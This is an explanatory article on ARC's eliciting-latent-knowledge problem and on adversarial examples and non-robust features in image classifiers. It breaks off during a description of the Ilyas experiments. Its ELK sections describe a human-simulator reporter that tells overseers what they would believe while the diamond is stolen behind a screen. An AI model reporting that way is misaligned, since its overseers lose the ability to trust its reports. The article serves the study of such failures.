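# Adversarial examples and the problem of translating an AI's beliefs into human concepts

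## What is eliciting latent knowledge, and what is an adversarial example?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check for themselves. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems act as their designers intend, posed the problem under that name in December 2021 as a thought experiment about AI systems more capable than their makers. An adversarial example is an input, most often a picture, that someone has changed slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model misjudges it. The idea came out of work on image classifiers in 2013. ELK and adversarial examples both raise the question of whether a trained model uses the same concepts as people do.

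### The vault and the diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, introduce the problem with a story about a diamond kept in a building full of sensors and actuators. An AI system operates the building to keep thieves out. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they do not know how to work the machinery. The system's core is a trained model called the predictor. Given what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, it forecasts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. People judge whether the forecast pictures look good, and another model learns to predict their judgments. A planner then searches many action sequences for one whose forecast looks good.

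A person can follow some plans from start to finish, but many are too complicated, and the owners can judge those only by the forecast picture. One such plan might let a thief carry off the diamond after placing a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the room with the diamond still there. The forecast for this plan looks excellent, and because ratings depend only on the picture, a plan that stops the thief would be rated no higher. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The post points out that the thief need not have outwitted the AI, because training rewarded whatever earned a good rating, and the photograph earns one.

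The owners could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it. This is partly because a sufficiently elaborate plan might defeat every sensor, and partly because they dislike the owners having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

Another place to look for the missing information is the predictor itself. To forecast correctly what the camera will show once the screen is up, the predictor has to take the screen into account, so something in its internal computation must reflect the tampering. One correct forecast is weak evidence of this, because a predictor that overlooked the thief would also forecast a diamond. The evidence is stronger when forecasts stay accurate over many complicated plans, including ones where the trick is later exposed, for instance because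 the screen rips. Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks and don't formally define it. Their clearest sign that a model knows about an event is that it correctly predicts the event's observable consequences while stating that the event did not occur.

If the predictor's computation does contain the fact, the owners would like to ask about it through a reporter, an added component that answers human questions using the predictor's internal computation. In ARC's sketch, the predictor first computes what is happening and then generates a video from the result, and the reporter branches off from the first stage. The owners would ask of every plan, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and discard the plan if the answer was no, without needing to understand how the trick worked.

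### Two reporters with the same training record

The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions that people can answer with confidence. The owners could let a weak AI run the vault, so that they can understand everything it does, including clumsy attempts at tampering, from the video and the list of actions. They would then label each case and adjust the reporter until its answers matched the labels, hoping it would still answer correctly when the plans became too complicated for people to follow.

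ARC worries that two very different reporters pass this training equally well. One, the direct translator, converts what the predictor has worked out into the matching human concepts. Suppose the predictor keeps a record of what is at every position in space, while the owners think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The direct translator searches the record for the diamond and reports which of those descriptions fits. The other reporter, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the forecast video, and gives that as its answer without using the record.

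The two differ on the theft behind the screen. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* contrasts a vault where the diamond is safe with one where it is gone but the camera shows the same picture. The first and last rows below follow that comparison, and the middle row adds a theft that anyone can see. In each row, the question is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label a person would give |
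|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes (correct) |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No (correct) |
| A thief takes it behind an unnoticed screen | A diamond | No | Yes | Yes (wrong) |

The human simulator, which reports what people would believe, and the direct translator, which reports what the predictor believes, give the same answer whenever people label a case correctly and the predictor has the facts right. More examples of this kind do not help. As Astral Codex Ten puts it, a million cases of a safe diamond with an approving human cannot separate "the diamond is safe" from "humans think the diamond is safe". Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and the direct translator does not, so the wrong reporter scores better. With perfect labels the scores are equal, and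 Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter would result from gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. They considered a series of remedies and found a counterexample to each.

Nearly five years later, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this worry into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They model an evaluator who rewards answers according to its own best guess about the truth, and they count an answer as honest if it is the most probable one according to the AI's own model of the world. Suppose the evaluator never errs during training but would err in some situation that training leaves out. Any training method that treats all agents that perform optimally in training alike may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator errs in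 training in a way that an agent can learn, this outcome is certain. In one of their examples, an AI learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the AI may have learned to predict what the engineer would say, and the difference appears only with code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find.

The result with perfect labels shows that the bad outcome is possible, but not how often it would happen. It also concerns training that depends only on an agent's behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest trying feedback from methods that inspect a model's internals. There is some reason to think that such methods could find relevant information. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which restates ARC's contrast for language models, cites earlier work that recovered information about truth from directions in a model's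 internal activations, without supervision on those activations. The problem remains open, and in 2026 researchers at Anthropic still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

### Ontologies and narrow questions

Unlike ARC's report, Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables. An ontology is the set of basic concepts in which a person or a model represents the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses the word for the model of the environment that an agent uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. An ontology mismatch occurs when a model's concepts don't correspond in any simple way to human ones. The predictor that records what is at every position differs from its owners only mildly, because a short procedure can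 translate its record into their concept of where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues are far more worried about messy cases, where a person might not recognise the model's internal workings as concepts at all.

In such cases, Christiano and colleagues require only narrow elicitation. The reporter has to answer correctly only those questions that people already understand and whose answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew what was happening, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They accept that the reporter may leave important events unexplained if those events are so far beyond human understanding that people have no way to ask about them.

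They illustrate the boundary with a man called Bob who has tiny machines in his brain. Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because the machines have influenced one of his neurons. A reporter may attribute this to chance, since people expect no further explanation of a random choice. Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris. People would normally explain this answer by saying that he learned it in school, but if a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would have recalled it, the reporter would be plainly wrong to give that explanation. By the same standard, a reporter in the vault example need not explain the physics of an ingenious theft, as long as it does not say that the diamond is still there.

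ARC thinks this modest aim has a good chance of being enough for safety. If people can at least tell whether they are safe, they can leave their future selves to answer harder questions about what they want.

### Pictures that fool a classifier

An image classifier is a function *f* that takes the brightness values of a picture's pixels and returns one label from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make such a classifier return almost any label they liked. They took a picture *x*, chose a wrong label *l*, and looked for the smallest change *r* that would produce it:

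minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel of *x* + *r* between 0 and 1.

Here ‖*r*‖₂ measures the size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel), and the last condition ensures that the result is still a valid picture. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with an optimisation procedure. They called the resulting pictures adversarial examples. In their best-known demonstration, they changed photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, and AlexNet then labelled every one "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary digital image. They chose the displayed pictures at random, so the effect did not depend on finding pictures that were unusually easy to misclassify.

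The term "adversarial example" has since broadened. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) applies it to any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, including a stop sign visibly altered with stickers or paint. The question of concepts mainly concerns the original kind, which theorists still study. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from two pictures that look identical to the human eye but receive different labels.

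These errors looked like a malfunction in the network, because a change too small to see cannot turn a dog into an ostrich. Yet the same networks did very well on new photographs, and Szegedy and colleagues asked how they could do so and still fail on pictures indistinguishable from ordinary ones. They called the weak points "blind spots" and tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that an ordinary test almost never includes one, although there is one close to virtually every picture. A comparison with random noise fits this account. On images of handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable (a standard deviation of 1) still left 51% of the classifications correct, while deliberately chosen changes of about 0.06 left none correct. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) later described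 the prevailing view as one that treated adversarial examples as "aberrations".

One of the 2013 experiments suggested that adversarial examples are not random faults, because networks trained on different images evidently shared some weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 images of digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They then made adversarial examples against a network trained on the first half and tested them on a network trained on the second. The original examples caused errors 5.9% of the time. Enlarging the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

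A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple cause. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so a change η to the picture *x* alters its score as follows:

*w* · (*x* + η) = *w* · *x* + *w* · η.

If an attacker changes every pixel by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, a linear model's score rises by ε*mn*, where *n* is the number of pixels and *m* is the average size of a weight. The score can therefore change a lot in an image with many pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to share this weakness. They also attacked a linear model that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Setting ε to 0.25 raised the error rate to 99% while leaving the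 digits readable. This showed that linear models have the weakness too, although many had supposed it was peculiar to deep networks.

Goodfellow and colleagues still called it a flaw and hoped to fix it, but they also concluded that classifiers that do excellently on ordinary tests "are not learning the true underlying concepts" that determine the right label. They likened the result to a Potemkin village, a row of painted fronts with nothing behind them. That leaves open what the classifiers have learned instead. A network might have roughly our concept of an ostrich, with odd gaps that ordinary photographs never expose. Or it might sort pictures by something other than that concept, which matches our labels on ordinary photographs but not after a well-chosen change to them.

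## Why does ELK get harder when a model's concepts differ from ours?

A human simulator can pass training even when the AI and its owners use the same concepts for the vault. A difference in concepts makes the problem worse because it can cause attempts to get better labels to fail. It can also make the direct translator more complicated than the human simulator, so that a preference for simple models favours the simulator. *ARC's first technical report*, the notice announcing the Alignment Research Center's 2021 report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

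### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues set out the problem as a game between two players. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter. A "breaker" looks for a possible situation, even an unlikely one, in which this training produces a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer although the predictor has the information needed to answer correctly. ARC wants a method that works however capable AI becomes, because it fears that a method suited to human-level systems could fail soon after AI passes that level and leave too little time to find another.

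To keep the game concrete, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that run from each variable to those that depend on it. Given the variables it can observe, such as what the camera shows, a model can work out the probable values of the others. The person's net includes a variable for the diamond's location, but the predictor's net may contain quite different variables. Real networks are messier, but ARC expects that messiness would, if anything, make an honest reporter harder to train.

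In the original training, people watching the vault provided the labels, and a clever plan could fool them. The builder's first improvement is to have a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. An observer thinks of three others, sees no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right as long as the predictor has modeled the trick.

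The breaker responds with a reporter that still reasons in human concepts but does so more thoroughly than any observer. It checks all hundred flaws and finds number 9. It misses any trick that the predictor misses, but so does the direct translator, so training favors neither. The two reporters give different answers later, when the AI finds an attack that relies on something people do not know. For example, the AI might exploit a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. Nobody could discover this attack by reasoning more carefully with the human net, because the net does not contain that fact.

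The builder then proposes using AI assistants to improve human understanding. Several existing schemes try to make such assistants trustworthy by repeatedly dividing a task until a person can check each part, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these schemes work. An operator who has learned about the transistors can stage the attack and label it correctly. A reporter that uses only the old human net would get that case wrong.

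This time the breaker's objection is about how much computation the strategy needs. Gradient descent changes a model in whatever way improves its predictions, whereas people extend their knowledge by steps that they understand, and one method may need much more computation than the other to acquire the same knowledge. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold. Training a more powerful successor might take far less computation than training a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. They want a solution that needs only a little more computation than ordinary training, since developers would otherwise have a reason not to use it. Within that limit, the assistants may be unable to teach people everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that uses the best human-understandable Bayes net achievable within the limit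 would then pass every test and still miss attacks that depend on knowledge people weren't taught. Christiano and colleagues allow that someone might show that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can, but they do not see how.

The same objection applies to a more direct remedy. In the discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's call for solutions, a participant suggested rewarding the predictor during training for using concepts that people can understand. According to the reply, the most accurate predictor might be incomprehensible, so developers who accepted this restriction could lose out to those who did not. The approach might work in practice if it reduced accuracy only slightly and developers coordinated, but ARC was looking for a method that did not depend on those conditions.

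If gradient descent is good at finding accurate models, people could adopt the models it finds. The builder's third proposal, imitative generalisation, searches for the change to the human net that lets people predict best, with a penalty for changes they consider improbable. A person then uses the improved net to operate the vault and label the results. The builder hopes the search will add, for example, an account of transistors without changing the concepts of "diamond" and "robber".

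But the best net may have no "diamond" variable. Or the variable might remain but mean something different, which would be worse if nobody noticed. Someone who adopted such a net could predict what the camera would show next, but would have no clear way to tell from it whether the diamond was in the room, so they could label only the observations themselves. This is the ontology mismatch, and it defeats the proposal because better predictions no longer lead to better answers to the question the owners care about.

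Christiano and colleagues leave open the possibility that the problem can be solved. They imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the program. Working out its rules by ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years, but if we could watch the program run, we might need only a few years to find which parts of it correspond to the things we know. The right correspondence might be obvious once we had found it. But ARC has no description of how people would recognise the right correspondence that works for every model. Without one, a search for a reporter may again end with a human simulator.

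Ontology identification, the task of finding this correspondence, predates ELK. Christiano and colleagues trace it to de Blanc's 2011 paper on ontological crises, and say that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, were interested in it long before they were. They also regard it as essentially equivalent to John Wentworth's "pointers problem", the problem of finding what in the world, or in another model of it, corresponds to the hidden variables in an agent's model.

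### When the honest reporter is the longer one

If better labels cannot separate the two reporters, training might still choose between them by how they work. The simplest idea is to penalise complexity, so that training minimises

errors + λ × (length of the reporter),

where "length" means how much information it takes to specify the reporter, and λ sets how much length counts. When the labels contain no mistakes and both reporters match them equally well, the shorter one wins.

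At first this seems to favour honesty, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. The builder could increase this advantage by training a reporter to answer a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator would then need only a few definitions, but the simulator would still need the entire human model.

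Which reporter is shorter can change as the predictor grows. Let *H* be the length of the human simulator and *T*(*n*) the length of the direct translator for a predictor of size *n*. The penalty selects the direct translator only while *T*(*n*) < *H*. *H* depends on the human model, so it stays the same for every predictor. *T*(*n*) depends on how far the predictor's variables are from human concepts, and it has no obvious upper limit. Suppose the owners want to know how many people are in a room. This is fairly easy to work out if the predictor tracks solid objects. If it tracks molecules, the translator also has to define those objects in terms of molecules, and moving down to atoms and then to fields may add more definitions. The translator may eventually become longer than the simulator, and the penalty will then select the simulator.

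Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is not very realistic, and that it could not continue indefinitely because the physical world is finitely complex. But they think other mismatches could have the same effect, and that translation may already be complicated for existing deep networks. A reader of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a later post that works towards an impossibility result, raised the same concern that strongly demanding simplicity could rule out the direct translator when the predictor is very large and sophisticated.

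Penalising computation time looks more promising. A human simulator has to reason through the human net to answer even one question, whereas a direct translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. The breaker replies that if the predictor's net has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to consult a great many of them. The simulator's computation time depends mostly on the human net, and the training questions may not be hard enough to make it long. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample weaker than the earlier ones and leave open whether well-chosen hard questions could give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

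Another approach penalizes the reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor has to compute what happens in the vault before it can compute what the camera will show, so the penalty should count against a reporter that needs the finished video. In the breaker's counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, before it has worked out whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds that the diamond will be safe *or* that people will think so.

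A direct translator is also specific to one predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, and this test would be meaningless for a different predictor. A human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it works with many predictors, and the builder could penalise it for that. The breaker can respond with a simulator that first checks whether it is attached to the intended predictor and outputs nonsense if it is not. The check adds little length if the predictor has a short description, which is possible even for an enormous net. For example, a model of a vast number of atoms can apply the same few laws to all of them. But it would also have to specify how the atoms are arranged at the start, including those that make up people, and Christiano and colleagues do not regard the question as completely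 settled.

The builder can also compare answers across situations. If two cases are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only there looks suspicious. The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to look consistent under any check people can apply, and that the effort this takes again depends mostly on the human model. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight". The Alignment Research Center later discussed a related contest idea of rewarding reporters for more varied answers, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the camera shows the same thing. But a simulator can vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. It uses them to pick one of the situations that could have produced the video, with the probabilities a person would assign to them.

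### The Game of Life

The vault story leaves many details vague, so Christiano and colleagues also work through an example in code. They use John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step.

In the example, these cells are the whole of physics, but the people in this world cannot see them. They see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 grid, and they explain changes in these totals by supposing that objects exist. An object of type A has size 4 and stays still. One of type D has size 5, moves diagonally, and comes out of an "active" region on 2% of steps. "Active" and "stable" are catch-all words for patterns that people cannot explain better.

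The predictor has no variable for any of these objects. It predicts future totals from the possible histories of the grid that obey the rules and match the totals observed so far. Questions about objects still have definite answers in terms of cells. A D, for example, is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally, which players of the game call a glider.

Suppose someone asks how probable it is that there is a D at place *l* at time *t*. Let *P*(*c*) be the probability that the predictor gives to a history *c* of the grid. The two reporters add up different quantities over all the histories:

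- direct translator: Σ *P*(*c*) × [1 if *c* has the glider pattern at *l* and *t*, otherwise 0]
- human simulator: Σ *P*(*c*) × (probability a person would give to a D at *l* and *t* after seeing the totals from *c*)

The human simulator uses the cells only to calculate the totals, so it treats two histories with the same totals alike, even if only one contains a glider. It makes the same mistake in the vault when a screen hides the theft.

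The difference in length comes from what each reporter has to store. The direct translator needs a list of the cell patterns for every kind of object, and the list's length grows in proportion to the number of cells in those patterns. A glider fits into a 3-by-3 square, so nine entries of "alive" or "dead" are enough to describe it. An object that filled a 1,000-by-1,000 square could take up to a million entries if its pattern had no regularity. The human simulator needs the human account of how large objects are, how they move and how often they appear. Christiano and colleagues assume that this account grows more slowly than the number of cells. If so, the translator's list becomes longer than the human account once the objects are large enough, and a penalty on length selects the simulator.

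A penalty on computation time can fail in the same way. The translator must compare a pattern cell by cell, so its work also grows in proportion to the object's size. Christiano and colleagues assume that if objects were larger, people would observe the world correspondingly more coarsely, and the work of human inference would grow more slowly than the translator's. The failure depends on these assumptions, and they claim only that it is possible. Still, the example shows that the honest reporter can be both longer and slower than the human simulator, even when the translation is exact and easy to state.

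### How a model's concepts might differ

The Game of Life predictor describes the world at a lower level than people do. Christiano and colleagues treat this as the standard example of a mismatch. An AI might model the world as atoms where people think of solid bodies and fluids, or as vibrating strings where people use today's particle physics. They find such cases useful for constructing examples but doubt that they are likely. They also expect these cases to be comparatively manageable, because scientists could trace how the lower-level structures make up the familiar ones, and a suitable penalty could probably pick out the right translation.

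An AI might also work at a higher level than people do. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through a society, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. A reporter could still translate those principles into predictions about individuals. But the AI should also be good at predicting what individuals say, and training might produce a reporter that relies on that ability instead.

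Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the model's concepts are not simply higher-level or lower-level than ours, but they offer only rough suggestions of what this could involve. The model might mix rules of thumb about how to think with beliefs about the world, or it might reason directly from a mass of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy.

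Christiano and colleagues take their evidence from large language models. In 2021, some of the structures and computations inside these models were recognisable, but a great deal was not. They say that the models may think mostly in human concepts that researchers have yet to find, or that at least some of their thinking may be quite alien and have no short explanation. They add that models might become harder to understand as they reach and surpass human abilities. It would then be increasingly unclear whether a model was using words to express its own beliefs or to predict what a person would say.

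This is weak evidence of a mismatch, because a familiar concept stored in an unfamiliar form would also be hard to recognise. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that AIs will think in familiar ways, but they suspect this optimism may reflect a lack of imagination. They do not know whether ontology identification makes up 50% or 5% of ELK's remaining difficulty. The other main difficulty they see is that a predictor might itself learn or plan, and so gain further knowledge that the reporter would have to access. They think it is hard to judge how serious this is until they understand ontology identification better.

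### Does the difficulty depend on a mismatch?

In its call for proposals, ARC stated that all its counterexamples relied on an ontology mismatch between the predictor's Bayes net and the human one. A reader objected in the discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals* that most of the report's counterexamples did not seem to fit this description. The objection is sound for the early ones. The reporter that checks all hundred software flaws fails because it lacks a fact about transistors, even if its other concepts match the predictor's. The AlphaFold argument is about the effort needed to acquire knowledge.

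The reply conceded that the first group of counterexamples was not solely about mismatches, but maintained that everything after the report's section on mismatches was. It also clarified that when ARC discusses a mismatch, it assumes that a correct translation exists and that a capable AI could find it fairly easily if it had a reason to, just as a quantum physicist can still talk about tables and chairs. ARC does not have in mind an AI that simply lacks the concept of a diamond. ARC worries that training may give the AI no reason to find the translation, because simulating a person is simpler or scores better.

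Another participant argued that the mismatch was central, because without it AI systems could prevent the trickery by explaining things to people. That would help only if training had already made the explanations honest, and the theorem of Friedl and colleagues shows that shared concepts do not guarantee this. ELK can therefore be hard without a mismatch, but a mismatch weakens two of the most natural remedies. If the predictor had a variable for the diamond's location, people could learn to use an improved model without losing the concept they were asking about. The direct translator could also be short, since it might need to do little more than read that variable, and a penalty on length would then have a good chance of selecting it.

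## What are imperceptible predictive features, and how were they found?

Real image classifiers, unlike the imaginary predictor in the Game of Life example, may already rely on patterns that people do not use. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples can work by altering such patterns. On their account, a picture contains clues that really predict its label but that a very small change can reverse. Training rewards a classifier only for right answers, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over other clues that predict "cat" equally well. If the classifier also uses the fragile clues, an attacker can reverse them without changing the ears and tail.

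Ilyas and colleagues called the fragile clues non-robust features. Many writers also call them imperceptible, but imperceptibility is not part of the formal definitions.

The idea had forerunners. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), Jetley, Lord and Torr found that networks use certain directions in the space of possible images to tell classes apart, and are most vulnerable to changes along those same directions. A second forerunner included a worked example.

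### Many weak clues

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) devised an artificial task in which the fragile clues are the best ones available. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One input, *x*₁, equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also *d* weak inputs, where *d* is large. Each follows a bell curve centred on η*y* with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

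With *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak input has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 cancels out most of the random variation. The average is centred on 0.03*y* with a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely heavily on the average, which predicts the label better than *x*₁ does.

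An attacker who can move every input by up to 0.06 can push each weak input against the label, which moves its centre from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*. The average of the weak inputs then has the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time. The same push is far too small to change the sign of *x*₁. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier for their task that is wrong on a fraction δ of ordinary examples is right on at most a fraction 19δ of examples under attack. A classifier with 99% accuracy is therefore right at most 19% of the time under attack, however much data it has learned from.

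### Usefulness and robust usefulness

Ilyas and colleagues turned this contrast into general definitions. They consider pictures *x* with one of two labels, *y* = +1 or *y* = −1, such as "cat" and "dog". A feature is any function *f* that takes a picture and returns a number. It could measure how furry the picture looks, or something people have no word for. They rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and an average square of 1 over the data, which makes features comparable.

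A feature is ρ-useful, for some number ρ above zero, if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ.

E is the average over pictures and labels drawn from the data. The product *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so this average measures how well the two match. When both labels are equally common, the average is the ordinary correlation between feature and label.

A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it stays useful after the worst change an attacker could make:

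E[ inf *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] ≥ γ, where the infimum is over all δ in Δ(*x*).

Here δ is a change to the picture and Δ(*x*) is the set of changes the attacker may make. The infimum, "inf", is the lowest value that any of those changes can produce. A useful, non-robust feature has usefulness clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful even for γ = 0. After the worst change to each picture, the feature's average product with the label is negative, so on balance it predicts the wrong label.

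In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and uses the sign of the total to choose a class. For a deep network, Ilyas and colleagues treat the values in the last layer before the output as the features. Ordinary training increases the weight on any useful feature, whether or not it is robust. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the model, penalises reliance on non-robust features.

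### Two ways to build a fragile feature

The definitions are easiest to follow for features that are weighted sums of the inputs. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that for these features

robust usefulness = E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] − ε × ‖*a*‖⁎ / ‖*a*‖_Σ.

The list of weights is *a*, and ε is the size of the largest change allowed. Goh divides the weighted sum by its standard deviation over the data, ‖*a*‖_Σ, to give the feature a variance of 1. The quantity ‖*a*‖⁎ is the most that a change of size 1 can move the weighted sum. If the attacker may move every input by up to ε, ‖*a*‖⁎ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. As with the linear classifiers that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked, the effect of a change does not depend on the picture, so one can subtract the effect of the worst change from the ordinary usefulness.

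The first three rows below use the inputs from the artificial task, with ε = 0.06. The last row needs one more input, *z*, which is noise unrelated to the label, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Feature, before rescaling | Usefulness | Cost of the worst change | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| One weak input | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Sum of all 10,000 weak inputs | 0.95 | 1.90 | −0.95 |
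| *x*₁ + 100*z* | 0.64 | 4.29 | −3.65 |

The sum of the weak inputs is the kind of feature Ilyas and colleagues meant. Each input is nearly useless by itself, but together they predict the label better than *x*₁ does. A small shift in all of them changes the sum's usefulness from 0.95 to −0.95.

The mixture *x*₁ + 100*z* also meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. All its information about the label comes from *x*₁, which is robust. It is fragile only because the noise *z* is multiplied by 100, so an attacker can change the mixture greatly with a tiny change to *z*. Goh calls this contamination and regards it as a flaw in the definition. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their definition includes such features, but argue that their experiments rule them out as the explanation.

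Goh also broke down real pictures of trucks and frogs into basic patterns. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The finer patterns were less useful and less robust than the coarse ones, and no single pattern stood out as both useful and non-robust. He obtained useful, non-robust features only by combining patterns.

### A training set rebuilt from robust features

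The features of a deep network are too complicated to edit one by one, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to select which features a new set of pictures should contain. They first gave a network adversarial training, so that it relied mainly on robust features. For each training picture, they then picked a second one at random and adjusted its pixels, over 1,000 steps, until it produced nearly the same values in the network's last layer as the first picture. They gave the adjusted picture the first picture's label.

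Starting from a random picture removes the other features. Features that the robust network doesn't use should stay roughly as they were in the starting picture, which has no connection with the new label, so only the features the network uses should still predict that label.

They then used standard training to train a new network on the rebuilt pictures, and tested it on ordinary pictures. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test pictures that each network classified correctly. The limits on the attacker's changes use the same measure of size, ‖δ‖₂, as the 2013 experiments.

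| How the network was trained | No attack | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

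Ordinary training on the original pictures gave a network almost no resistance to attack, but ordinary training on the robust set gave it a good deal. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on what the training pictures contain. The control shows that rebuilding pictures does not by itself make a network robust. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used for rebuilding, so the pictures probably did not merely encode the first network's weights.

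But under changes of up to 0.25, the new network scored 48%, while the adversarially trained one scored 82%. Ilyas and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the difference between rebuilt and ordinary pictures, since the new network scored 62% under attack on rebuilt pictures it had not seen. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and also found a large gap. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 steps, the adversarially trained network scored 61.6% and the one trained on the robust set scored 2.0%.

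Crawford and colleagues used the network trained on the "robust" pictures to rebuild the training set a second time. The new pictures resembled their random starting points, much as they do when an ordinary network guides the process, so the network was evidently still using non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues concluded that the "robust" pictures still contain such features. The procedure therefore favours robust features but does not remove the rest.

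### Pictures that look mislabelled

In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues did the reverse and built a training set in which only non-robust features should help. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network on ordinary pictures.
2. For each training picture, choose a target class.
3. Change the picture slightly until the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the changed picture with the target class.
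5. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

For CIFAR-10, the total size of each change (its Euclidean length) was at most 0.5. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so a change spread evenly over them would alter each by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 steps of brightness. A person still sees a dog in a picture of a dog altered towards "cat", so to them the label "cat" is wrong.

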